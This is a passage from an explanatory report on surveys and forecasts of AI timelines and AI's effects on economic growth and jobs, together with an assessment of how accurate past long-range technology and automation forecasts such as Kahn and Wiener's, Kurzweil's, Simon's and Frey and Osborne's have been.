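The raw answers show why. If economists are ranked by the probability they gave the rapid scenario, the one a quarter of the way up said 6.7% and the one three-quarters of the way up said 20%. That 13-point difference changes expected growth in 2030 by about 0.13 percentage points, because typical growth forecasts are only about one point higher in the rapid scenario than in the others. If economists are ranked instead by their growth forecasts for the rapid scenario, those at the same positions said 2.9% and 4.5%, a gap of 1.6 points.

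The method misses some disagreement about AI because it merges the slow and moderate scenarios. Economists differed most over the slow scenario, and the middle half of them gave it probabilities from 17% to 60%. Moving 43 percentage points of probability from moderate to slow progress lowers expected growth by about 0.26 percentage points, and the decomposition counts this difference as disagreement about the economy. Participants could also interpret the same scenario label differently, and "rapid" has no upper limit. These problems make the values in the last row of the table too small, though probably not by enough to reverse the result for these economists.

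The result may not hold for the wider debate. For someone who expects 30% growth in the rapid scenario, raising its probability from 6.7% to 20% adds almost four percentage points to expected growth. Few people with that expectation took part, but Cunningham's collection includes models that produce growth that fast. He could be right about the argument between AI optimists and sceptics even if he is wrong about the differences among academic economists.

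A forecaster who says "human-level AI by 2032" also needs to say how quickly firms will use it and how much growth, employment or income will then change. Even if economists knew that the rapid scenario would arrive by 2030, their typical 80% interval for growth in 2050 would run from 1% to 7%. That knowledge would make them less sure about growth, since the standard deviation of their combined forecasts for 2030 is a third larger in the rapid scenario than when no scenario is assumed.

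### When machines could do every task

The best-known forecasts of when AI will reach particular capabilities come from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. One question is about high-level machine intelligence, which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* tells respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. Another question is about full automation of labour, the point when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people.

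The researchers' answers put full automation decades after high-level machine intelligence. Yet a job is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every job, and full automation should be feasible no later than high-level machine intelligence. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, gives the results of the latest round. AI Impacts collected those answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, gives the full-automation dates from the previous two rounds.

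| Year of answers | Every task, 50% chance by | Every occupation, 50% chance by | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | much later | – |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Portfolio reports that the survey team do not know why the gap is so large, though they think the different definitions and wording contribute. AI Impacts asked only some participants the every-task question, so the gap does not mean that individuals contradicted themselves. One possible explanation is that the word "occupation" makes people think of real nurses and judges, along with their employers, licences and customers, while "task" sounds more like a laboratory test. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes full automation as requiring economic deployment, although the question is only about what machines could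 do, so some participants probably read it that way too.

In the 2024 round, changing the question's wording moves the date by 56 years, much more than the every-task date has moved between rounds. The every-task answer is therefore unreliable as a date, but its trend is more informative because the answers to both wordings have moved in the same direction. In 2016 the expected wait for machines that could do every task was 45 years, and by the end of 2024 it was 18. Eight years of that 27-year drop reflect the passage of time, and the other 19 reflect a change of opinion. The largest change came between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT appeared.

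Analysts also have to make choices when they turn the answers into one date. Some AI Impacts questions fix the probability ("in what year will there be a 50% chance?") and others fix the year ("how likely is it within 20 years?"). Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts must then fit a curve to each person's few answers and combine the curves, and that both steps involve judgement. If three researchers answer 2030, 2040 and 2150, the middle answer is 2040 but the average is 2073, because the 2150 answer raises it.

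### Dates for artificial general intelligence

The Forecasting Research Institute, which also worked on Karger and colleagues' survey, runs a panel of AI scientists, company staff, policy researchers, economists and skilled forecasters ("superforecasters"). In April and May 2026 it asked them about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median panellist gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median date for that agreement is 2050 among the experts and 2047 among the superforecasters.

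The experts' median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century. Multiplying the 80% chance that it does by the 50% chance that it then comes by 2050 gives a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, so on these numbers the experts' unconditional median is later than 2050. The calculation is rough, because the two figures are medians that may come from different people.

This AGI is easier to achieve in one way than AI Impacts' high-level machine intelligence, because it doesn't require physical work such as bricklaying or plumbing, yet its forecast date is later. The Forecasting Research Institute asked different people, and its question requires most of the panel to agree that AGI has arrived, which could take time. Prediction markets and forecasts based on computing power give earlier dates than either survey. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* puts their central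 estimates in the 2030s.

Some researchers think AGI is already here under a looser definition. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, describes an online poll of 103 AI researchers that the publication Cybernews ran in October 2026. The poll defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for. About 22% of the researchers said AGI already exists, and another 44% expected it within five years. Yet 52% also thought AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough. The poll is small and may not represent AI researchers in general, but it shows how much answers about AGI's arrival depend on whether AI has to master a wide range of work or every occupation.

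### Published forecasts of growth

Cunningham's collection contains 14 forecasts made between 2023 and 2025. The lowest is Acemoglu's 0.07 extra percentage points of productivity growth a year. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) expects about 0.2 points for Europe and the investment bank Goldman Sachs about 1.5 points for the United States, once firms have widely adopted AI. Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek reach 2.8 points by assuming that AI speeds up innovation as well as everyday work. The next highest forecasts are Korinek and Suh's 18% and the 30% from Epoch AI's GATE model. These two are total growth rates, although Cunningham lists them as extra growth. The extra growth is about 16 and 27 points.

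As with Acemoglu and Korinek, the twelve lower forecasts are mostly about savings on existing work and the two high ones about nearly full automation. Even people who build models that produce such high forecasts may not believe them. Ege Erdil, the lead author of GATE, has said he does not expect US growth to average 30% over the next ten years. Karger and colleagues' AI experts partly fill the gap between the lower and high forecasts, with a typical 90th percentile of 9.3% for growth in 2050 in the rapid scenario.

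The low forecasts agree partly because they share a method. The IMF economists applied Acemoglu's formula to Europe with almost the same inputs: AI can help with a fifth of tasks, 23% of those are worth automating, and automation saves 27% of the labour cost. A European Central Bank forecast of about 0.3 points also uses his method, and the Penn Wharton Budget Model's forecast of 0.15 points uses the same 23% figure. If that figure is too low, all of these forecasts are too low, so they don't independently confirm one another.

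Anthropic has published scenarios for planning policy rather than forecasting. Karger and colleagues describe a 2025 framework in which the company matches responses to the severity of the disruption, from modest training grants in mild cases to sovereign wealth funds and new kinds of tax in extreme ones. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested in 2025 that AI could push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within five years. The economists expect unemployment of 6% in 2030 even in the rapid scenario.

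In October 2026 the Financial Times published a survey of 94 economists in Asia, the US and Europe. Búsqueda's *La economía mundial se encamina a un auge impulsado por IA*, a Spanish version of the article, reports that 54% expect AI to bring significant economic gains to many or almost all G20 countries over the next decade. Most expect no large or lasting rise in unemployment. These answers sound more optimistic than Karger and colleagues' results but are probably consistent with them. The World Bank expects world productivity growth to average about 0.8% a year this decade, down from 1.4% in the 2000s. An economist could reasonably call an extra 0.6 points significant because it would reverse that whole decline, though growth would still be far from explosive.

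Business surveys use similarly vague terms. Gulf News' *WEF survey* reports that 69% of the chief economists polled by the World Economic Forum in August 2026 expected meaningful productivity gains from AI, while 61% did not expect the boom in data centres to create many jobs. Nobody can later check whether the 69% were right, because "meaningful" has no number or deadline attached.

### Who answers, and what they stand to gain

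Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, and 147 (3%) finished the survey. They later removed 26 who did not meet their criteria. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, and only two of the 69 came from the list of well-known economists, which included Nobel laureates. Giving underrepresented groups more weight, based on experience and continent, made little difference to the results. But this weighting cannot correct for interest in the subject, and someone willing to spend eight hours on AI forecasts has probably thought about AI more than most economists.

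AI Impacts sent its latest survey to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023, and about 10% replied. After removing people it had invited by mistake, it analysed 1,580 responses. Portfolio notes that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less. These researchers see unreleased models first, so the forecast dates may be too late if those models lead them to expect faster progress. The answers were also more than 18 months old when they were published.

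Company researchers have their own bias, however. Many own shares in their employers, which gain value if investors expect rapid progress, and people who expect little from AI are less likely to join an AI company. Academic economists have less money at stake but may worry more about their reputation. An economist who wrongly forecasts 2.5% growth shares the mistake with respected colleagues, while a forecast of 15% could be embarrassing for years. The superforecasters earned their status on geopolitical questions, which may be poor preparation for estimating growth 25 years ahead.

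Payment did little to correct these biases. Karger and colleagues paid experts $100 an hour and offered $500 prizes for the best explanations, not for the most accurate forecasts. The prizes encourage careful reasoning, but a well-argued conventional answer can win as easily as a correct one. Rewarding accuracy would be easy for the 2030 questions, which will resolve within a few years, but hardly anyone will change an answer today for a prize due in 2050. The money came from Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Cotra and Karnofsky worked on AI timelines. There is little sign that this funding pushed the results towards rapid change, since the economists' forecasts are far more cautious than Cotra's.

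## How accurate have long-range technology forecasts been?

Nobody can yet check the surveys' figures for 2050, but the target dates of many older technology forecasts have passed. Published accuracy scores for these forecasts range from 3% to 89%. Much of that range comes from how researchers chose the forecasts and what they counted as correct. Forecasters have generally done better on computing and communications than on other technologies. Few studies have scored forecasts of economic effects, the kind that matters most for judging when AI will outweigh human labour.

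### How to score old forecasts

A fair study starts with a set of forecasts chosen without regard to how they turned out, such as every prediction in one book. The forecasts people still quote are a bad sample because most either came true or were laughably wrong. Researchers decide what will count as correct before they look at the evidence. Several judges then score each forecast separately, which shows how much the result depends on one person's opinion. The researchers also need a baseline, such as the score of a simple rule like "nothing will change", and should report how many forecasts they couldn't judge.

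The measured accuracy of a set of forecasts can depend heavily on how judges treat the vague ones. Suppose a book makes 100 predictions, of which 30 clearly came true, 20 clearly failed and 50 are too vague to judge. Its accuracy is 60% if the judges exclude the vague predictions, 30% if they count them as failures and 80% if they count them as successes.

In a review for Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser found it hard to learn much from forecasts made ten or more years ahead. Many were too vague. One from 1964 expected "a central data storage facility with wide access" between 1971 and 1991, which could be true of several decades depending on whether "wide" means thousands of users or billions. A 1977 forecast that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000 is much easier to score. But even precise forecasts can lack good data to check them against. For a 1967 forecast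 of the US population aged 14 and over, researchers found two sources that disagreed substantially, and one counted only people aged 15 and over.

Muehlhauser also complained that forecasters rarely gave probabilities, so nobody can tell how confident they were, and that most studies had no useful baseline. He added that forecasters often had little reason to aim for accuracy because nobody planned to check their work. When one method scored better than another, its questions may have been easier. He was unsure how far the old results applied to forecasts by his own foundation's staff, who often wrote them quickly and about different subjects.

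The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) argues that a forecast succeeds if it leads to better decisions, whether or not it is accurate. For example, a warning is useful if it prompts people to prevent the disaster it predicts. But someone deciding how much to save in case AI cuts their working life short needs a date that is roughly right.

### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

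In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, published *The Year 2000*, which lists 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, reports that a panel judged fewer than half the forecasts to be right and on time. The share was about 80% in computing and communications and below about 50% in every other field.

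Muehlhauser explains in a separate article on the book that eight judges rated each forecast on a scale where 1 meant it came true and was remarkable, 2 meant it came true and was good, 3 meant it had not yet come true, and 5 meant it was absurd. A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45 of the 100 met that standard. The best forecasts included cheap worldwide communication and the pervasive use of computers in business. The worst included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

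The scale mixes whether a forecast came true with how impressive it was. If five judges give a forecast a 2 and three give it a 3, it averages 2.4 and fails, although most judges think it came true. If four judges give it a 1 and four give it a 3, it passes. The 45% is therefore a rough figure, though this problem is unlikely to explain the large gap between computing and the other fields. Albright's explanation is that computers and communications equipment were already getting steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967, and continued to do so.

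Kahn and Wiener were also far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates on their list. Muehlhauser considered whether they might have meant something weaker, but a second list in the book makes that unlikely. They described its 25 "less likely" innovations as even bets, give or take a factor of five, which means odds between 1:5 and 5:1, or probabilities between 17% and 83%. They must therefore have put the first 100 above 83%. If they gave each of them 90% and 45 came true, their Brier score was 0.45 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.81 = 0.45, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time.

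The 80% for computing is harder to judge, because nobody asked other experts in 1967 to rate the same list, and businesses were already buying computers.

### Larger collections

New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) describes a much larger collection, which Carie Mullins of the Tauri Group compiled for the US Defense Department in 2012. Her team took 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents, considered 2,092 specific enough to assess, and checked 1,055 against later evidence. A related journal article by Fye, Mullins and two colleagues tested nine characteristics of forecasts. Only the forecasting method and the number of years ahead had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Forecasts based on numerical trends did better than those based on opinion, and short-range forecasts did better than long-range ones.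 Forecasts about computers and robots again did better than those about other technologies.

*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports that the success rates in an article by Fye and colleagues were 38% to 39% for forecasts up to ten years ahead and 14% for longer ones. A forecast was counted as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date. A 20-year forecast could therefore be off by six years, but a two-year forecast by only about seven months. The long-range forecasts did much worse despite this extra leeway. Fye and colleagues excluded forecasts more than 20 years ahead as outliers, so the 14% rate is weak evidence about the accuracy of forecasts for 2050.

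Open Philanthropy funded a 2018 follow-up by Mullins that focused on long-range forecasts, but Muehlhauser advises against drawing major conclusions from it. Mullins treated every forecast as a claim about the year in which something would first happen, which led to some odd verdicts. One 1972 forecast in the collection put atmospheric carbon dioxide at 380 parts per million by 2000. The level was about 370 that year and reached 380 around 2005. The forecast failed on a plain reading, but if it is treated as a claim about when the level would first reach 380, a 30% rule would allow it eight years' leeway and count it as a success.

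Kott and Perconti's own study is much more encouraging. They took 81 forecasts about military technology in 2020 from five 1990s sources, including a thriller, a magazine article and a think-tank report. Ten senior Army scientists scored the forecasts in their own fields, with at least four judging each one. They counted a technology as available if anyone in the world had built and fully tested it, offered it for sale or used it even experimentally, and they could give partial credit. The average score was 0.76. Forecasts about information technologies, such as sensors and cyber warfare, averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, vehicles and armour averaged 0.65.

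The share of forecasts that were right depends on the definition of success. It is 81% if a forecast must score at least 0.5, and 73% if it must score more than 0.5. Kott and Perconti also suggest counting any forecast that pointed to a promising area of research, which gives 89%. This test is very generous, because research can stay promising for decades without producing anything.

Their method probably raised the score in other ways, because they excluded vague statements and did not count important technologies that none of the sources had predicted. Other choices may have lowered it. They removed qualifications such as "if research progresses", which could have made cautious forecasts look wrong, and the judges finished two years before 2020, so some late arrivals may have gone uncounted. They also had no baseline to compare the score with. Both authors held senior posts at the US Army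 Research Laboratory, which had reason to welcome evidence that long-range forecasts can guide research spending. In *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (2025), a paper for NATO, they repeat the figure of "76% or better". But a reader in 1999 could not have used an average of 76% to tell which forecasts to believe. Two sources on the list, for example, disagreed about whether aircraft would have electromagnetic guns by 2020.

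Kott and Perconti also describe a small study by Parente and Anderson-Parente of forecasts about mental health care. In 1981 a panel predicted that nine developments would happen within 30 years and that nine others would not, and 13 of the 18 predictions were right. Someone tossing a coin would get at least 13 right about 5% of the time.

| Study | Years ahead | What counted as correct | Share correct |
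|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | up to 33 | Average rating of 2 or better | 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | up to 10 | Happened near the predicted date | 38–39% |
| Fye and colleagues | 11 or more | Happened near the predicted date | 14% |
| Parente and Anderson-Parente | 30 | Happened, or did not, as predicted | 72% |
| Kott and Perconti | 20–30 | Existed by the time of judging, with part marks | 76% |

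The gap between 14% and 76% is smaller than it looks because the two studies counted successes differently. Suppose someone in 1996 predicted a guided mortar round by 2020 and a company built one in 2005. Kott and Perconti would count the forecast as a success, but Fye and colleagues would count it as a failure because the round wasn't built within about seven years of 2020.

### Famous futurists and lenient judges

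Dan Luu, a software engineer and blogger, started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists to avoid choosing people by their accuracy. The inventor Ray Kurzweil scored 7% for accuracy, the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the business writer Patrick Dixon 10%. Most of the others had made too few predictions that he could judge. Alvin Toffler's, for example, were mostly too vague.

To learn what makes forecasts accurate, Luu added people he remembered as good forecasters, which he admits biases the comparison. The programmer Steve Yegge scored 50%. The economist Bryan Caplan scored 100%, mostly by betting against other people's extreme claims. Luu concludes that accurate forecasters know their subject in depth and learn from their mistakes, while poor ones apply one big idea to everything. This is plausible, but the comparison can't establish it because he chose the accurate group for being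 accurate. Caplan's score also shows that a simple hit rate rewards safe predictions.

The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, an admirer of Kurzweil, credited him with 115 correct predictions out of 147 and another 12 that were off by only a year or two, or 86% in all. Luu checked the Wikipedia list that Diamandis had cited and got 7%. Leaving out the 12 near misses only lowers Diamandis's figure to 78%, so nearly all of the disagreement must come from how they interpreted the predictions or from differences between their lists.

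One of Luu's examples is life expectancy. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that it was rising by almost half a year annually and would be rising by more than a year annually within a decade. Luu puts the actual annual rise at 0.3 years worldwide and 0.2 in the United States. By 2016 Kurzweil expected to reach the same milestone by 2029, so his predicted date had moved from 2011 to 2029. Luu calls this habit of bending the evidence towards fast growth "rounding up".

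A similar dispute concerns predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Arb Research, a consultancy, scored these predictions, and in 2022 Karnofsky took the results as a sign that past futurists had done reasonably well. Luu disagrees, and thinks people who write about the long-term future also tend to score predictions too generously.

Asimov's 1964 essay about life in 2014 shows how much people can disagree about whether a forecast was accurate. Kott and Perconti note that journalists praised its accuracy fifty years later, but they know of no study that scored it. Asimov expected electroluminescent panels to be in common use, with softly glowing walls and ceilings. A lenient judge might count LED screens and lamps as fulfilling this prediction, while a strict one would not, because hardly anyone has glowing walls. Asimov also correctly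 predicted that only unmanned craft would have landed on Mars. An admirer can quote the Mars prediction and leave out the walls, so a fair score has to cover the whole essay.

### Expert probabilities over 25 years

Hit rates don't show whether forecasters knew which of their predictions were doubtful. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored probabilities that people gave in 1988 and 1997 for events over the following 5, 10 and 25 years. One set of questions was about whether particular countries would openly become nuclear powers. The other, used only in 1997, was about border changes and regions breaking away. Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Some of the participants specialised in one of the two subjects.

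| Subject | Share that happened within 25 years | Specialists' Brier score | Other participants' Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 12% | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Borders and secession | 23% | 0.097 | 0.092 |

Specialists made clearly better forecasts than the other participants about nuclear weapons, but not about borders. When specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance of becoming a nuclear power, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the other participants, so they weren't simply predicting danger everywhere.

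These scores are much better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%, but that is a poor baseline for rare events. Giving every country a 12% chance of going nuclear within 25 years would score about 0.10, compared with about 0.05 for the specialists. Giving every border question 23% would score about 0.17, compared with roughly 0.15 for the participants. Nobody in 1997 could have known how often these events would happen, so beating these baselines took some skill, although the margin on borders was small.

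Tetlock and colleagues suggest that specialists did better on nuclear weapons because the science of building them is much better understood than the causes of border changes. A specialist could also forecast fairly well by asking a few questions, such as whether a country has an active weapons programme and whether it feels threatened. In 1997, one participant named India, Pakistan and North Korea as the main worries, and judging by the forecasts, other specialists agreed.

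The evidence is thin, however. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, and participants spent only about a minute on each country. The answer scale went up in steps of 10%, so people who thought a risk was below 10% had to round it, and 65% of all answers were zero. The main test of expertise on nuclear weapons compares 126 combinations of country and period, but all the positive outcomes come from three countries, so the specialists' advantage might look quite different if Pakistan had never tested a bomb.

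Participants also tended to underestimate how risk builds up over time. If an event has a 10% chance in each five-year period, its chance over 25 years is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. Most participants who gave at least 10% for the first five years gave less for the longer periods than this formula implies. A forecaster who gives explosive growth a 10% chance by 2031 and only 15% by 2051 may be making the same mistake, unless they have a reason to think the risk will fall. Averaging participants' answers helped, especially over 25 years, and the average beat most individuals.

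Forecasts of nuclear war show the limits of any such score. Specialists in nuclear weapons gave it an average chance of 5% over ten years, and the other participants gave it 13%. The specialists scored better only because no war happened. Similarly, economists who give explosive growth a very low probability will have the best scores in every year without it, whether or not that probability was justified.

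### What becomes possible, when, and with what effect

In *Futurism's Track Record*, Muehlhauser writes that past futurists were fairly good at predicting what would become technically possible, but were often too optimistic about dates and showed little ability to predict social consequences or which products would sell. He describes these findings as impressions from reading many old predictions, and notes that a systematic survey would be expensive. Many writers on forecasting have come to similar conclusions.

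Some evidence suggests that forecasters can predict what will be possible. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts from expert panels had the highest share of events that eventually happened, while numerical trends were better at predicting when. But forecasters can never do worse on whether something will happen than on whether it will happen on time, because an event that happens on time has also happened. A forecast without a deadline is also nearly impossible to prove wrong, since something like human hibernation might still arrive in 2150. To show skill at predicting what is possible, a study would have to compare forecasters with a baseline on both questions, and none of these studies does.

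The evidence on whether forecasters are too optimistic about dates is mixed. Kurzweil's life-expectancy forecast was too optimistic, as were many of Kahn and Wiener's failed forecasts. But Fye and colleagues found that forecasts overestimated the wait about as often as they underestimated it. Kott and Perconti also cite the TechCast forecasting project, which reports average errors of +3/−1 years on forecasts ten years ahead. That result may be too favourable, because TechCast seems to have relied on expert opinion to decide when each technology had reached its target level of use.

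The claim about social effects has the least systematic support, mainly because researchers have avoided scoring such forecasts. Kott and Perconti left out their sources' predictions about how armies would fight, although they thought many of them had been very perceptive. The mental health study is a partial exception, and its forecasters did fairly well. Most of the other evidence is anecdotal. For example, a reader commenting on Muehlhauser's post notes that writers had expected airships to capture cities and sink navies, but the ones inventors eventually built were slow, fragile and dangerous.

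There is still good reason to expect economic effects to be harder to predict. New Space Economy distinguishes five claims that forecasters often conflate: that a technology is feasible, has been demonstrated in a prototype, is in practical use, has been widely adopted by customers, and has had a large economic effect. If the technology is certainly feasible and each of the four later stages has a 70% chance of arriving by a given date once the previous one has, the chance of a large economic effect by then is only 24%.

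A forecast that AI will outweigh human labour is a claim about the last of these stages. The good record of computing forecasts is more relevant to forecasts of what AI systems will be able to do, and even there it gives limited reason for confidence. Moravec relied on the kind of steady computing trend that Albright recommends, but human-level AI did not arrive by the dates he predicted.

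## How did earlier predictions about AI and work turn out?

A prediction that machines will take over people's work usually combines claims about what machines will be able to do and by when, how that will affect jobs and wages, and how people will live as a result. A forecaster can be right about some of these and wrong about others.

### Simon and comparative advantage

Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research who later won the Nobel Prize in economics, wrote in 1960 that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016) shows that this much-quoted line comes from a passage about the jobs people would still have in 1980. Simon argued that firms would give machines the tasks in which their advantage over people was greatest. People would do the rest, even if machines could do that too.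 Economists call this the principle of comparative advantage.

Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, quotes Simon's hypothetical example of computers that are 1,000 times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic but only 100 times faster than stenographers at taking dictation. A firm with limited computer time will use it for arithmetic, where each hour replaces more human work, so it will employ fewer bookkeepers and more stenographers.

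Simon was wrong that machines would be able to do any work by 1980. He also wrote that it would be surprising if computers did not match the brain's problem-solving abilities within ten years. He thought machines were much further from replacing eyes, hands and legs, which is hard to reconcile with his claim about all work. In 1957 he had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty years for one to beat the champion.

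His employment forecasts were much more accurate. He expected people to move out of routine production and clerical work into maintenance, management, design and personal services. Langlois thinks this describes the later service economy remarkably well. Harvard Magazine (2016) notes that the boom of the late 1960s ended fears of mass unemployment from automation, and that the share of the population in work has risen over the past several decades.

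However, these results are a poor test of the argument from comparative advantage, because the machines Simon assumed never arrived. People kept many jobs after 1980 because no machine could do them. Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee good pay, because the cost of using a machine limits what people can charge for the same work. If computer time costs $2 an hour, a stenographer who is 100 times slower can charge at most 2 cents an hour. So although people will always be relatively best at some kind of work, it may not pay enough to live on.

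Simon tackled wages in his 1965 book *The Shape of Automation*. Digitopoly's *An old result on automation and wages* (2019) explains his argument, which imagines an economy with a single product that people can either consume or use as capital. Making one unit takes *a* hours of labour and *b* units of capital. The price of the product is 1, and competition makes costs equal to it:

w × a + (1 + r) × b = 1

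Here w is the hourly wage and r is the interest rate. If a and b are both 0.5 and the interest rate is 10%, the wage is 0.9. If a new method reduces either a or b, costs fall below the price, so producers expand and the wage rises until costs equal the price again. Cutting b to 0.4, for example, raises the wage to (1 − 0.44)/0.5 = 1.12.

Wages can fall only if a new method uses more capital and makes capital scarce. Suppose the method needs 0.2 hours of labour and 0.7 units of capital. At 10% interest the wage would rise to 1.15, but if demand for capital pushes the interest rate up to 20%, the wage drops to 0.8. In a comment below the article, Ben Moll says that he and two colleagues have overturned Simon's result in a model where the supply of capital cannot expand freely. Simon's equation also assumes that production always needs some labour. If it needs none, the wage drops out of the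 equation, so the argument doesn't apply to full automation.

Simon was too optimistic about income. Technology Job Is No Excuse's *Automation Anxiety* (2013) quotes a sceptical review in which the economist Robert Heilbroner says Simon expected the average family to earn $28,000 a year, in 1966 dollars, after the turn of the century. That is about $149,000 in 2000 prices, more than twice what the average American family earned that year. Heilbroner objected that demand would reach a ceiling, but there is little sign that it has.

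### Moravec, Kurzweil and computing power

In 1988, Moravec forecast human-level AI between 2010 and 2020, based partly on an estimate of the brain's computing power. According to the Astral Codex Ten scene wiki's *Hans Moravec*, he put it at about 10^13 operations a second and assumed that a computer this fast would be enough for human-level intelligence. Supercomputers reached that speed in the early 2000s and graphics cards for home computers in the late 2010s, but neither produced human-level AI. His calculation omitted the computing needed to train such a system. GPT-4.5 took more than 10^26 operations to train, which would take a computer doing 10^13 a second over 300,000 years.

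Ray Kurzweil made a much longer list of dated predictions in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked volunteers to score them on a five-point scale from true to false. *Assessing Kurzweil* describes the first round, in which volunteers made 531 assessments of 172 predictions for 2009 and found about as many right as wrong.

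Armstrong divided Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 into 105 statements, and 34 volunteers made 3,078 assessments of them. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports that 12% of the verdicts were true, 12% weakly true, 10% undecided, 15% weakly false and 52% false. Kurzweil did especially badly on virtual reality. He expected phone calls with three-dimensional images realistic enough to be mistaken for someone in the room, and a fully convincing artificial sense of touch. Some of these inventions may just be late. Scoring the list again in 2029 would help show whether they are, although the score would probably rise anyway because technologies rarely disappear once they arrive.

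Kurzweil scored his own predictions much higher than the volunteers did. The 86% score that Diamandis repeated was Kurzweil's own, from 2010, for his predictions for 2009. Armstrong's list was longer, with 172 predictions, but the 127 that Kurzweil counted as correct or nearly so would still be 74% of it, well above the volunteers' result.

Kurzweil's forecast of economic growth failed more clearly. In *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) examines a 2001 essay in which he argued that the US economy could safely grow by more than 3.5% a year and that recessions would probably be shallow and short. From 2002 to 2024, growth exceeded 3.5% only in 2004 and in 2021, when the economy was recovering from the pandemic. The recession that began in 2007 was the deepest since the Great Depression. Kurzweil left the key paragraph out of later reprints of the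 essay.

Kurzweil has since argued that GDP misses most of the value of information technology because so much of it is free. He estimates that social media gave Americans over $1 trillion of benefits in 2019 but added only $36 billion of advertising revenue to GDP. His method values time spent on social media as if it were paid work, and FAI doubts that professional economists take it seriously. Even if the estimate is right, the forecast was still wrong. US GDP was about $21 trillion in 2019, so an extra $1 trillion would raise it by about 5%. Spread over the 15 years from Facebook's launch to 2019, that adds 0.3 percentage points a year to growth of around 2%. If GDP also misses most of AI's benefits, growth statistics will be a poor way to check forecasts about AI.

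### Frey and Osborne's 47%

In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation. They started with official descriptions of 702 occupations. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 of these occupations by hand as automatable or not. They then trained a statistical model to predict the labels from nine features of each occupation, such as how much manual dexterity, originality or negotiation it required. The model gave every occupation a probability of being automatable, and those above 70% counted as high risk.

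The model gave accountants and auditors, for example, a 94% probability of belonging with the occupations the researchers had labelled automatable. This doesn't mean that 94% of accountants would lose their jobs. Frey and Osborne estimated what could become technically possible, perhaps within a decade or two. They did not model wages, the cost of the machines, regulation or the creation of new jobs. Many news reports still presented the 47% as a forecast of job losses, but nobody can score it as one because it had no firm date and was not a prediction about employment.

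Other economists objected to treating whole occupations as automatable. Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn (2016) used survey data on individual workers' tasks and estimated that only 9% of American jobs were at high risk. People with the same job title do different things, and most do some work that is hard to automate.

American employers had over 20 million more people on their payrolls in 2024 than in 2013. Alexandre Georgieff and Anna Milanez studied 21 countries for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, using a later measure of automation risk. Over the decade to 2019, employment grew by about 6% in high-risk occupations and 18% in low-risk ones. Such rankings may therefore help predict where jobs will grow more slowly, although other changes also affected these occupations. But part of Frey and Osborne's ranking now looks mistaken, because they treated originality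 as a barrier to automation and AI can now write and draw well enough to compete for some creative work.

### Hanson's subfield estimates

Robin Hanson has long expected AI to take much longer than most researchers expect. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in 2019, he explains why he distrusts researchers' estimates that human-level AI is 40 or 50 years away. He thinks people forget practical obstacles when asked such a general question, just as they will probably say yes if asked whether they will have a happy marriage, but will think of specific problems if asked whether their current relationship will go well next week. He also points out that researchers give much later dates if the question is when most people will lose their jobs.

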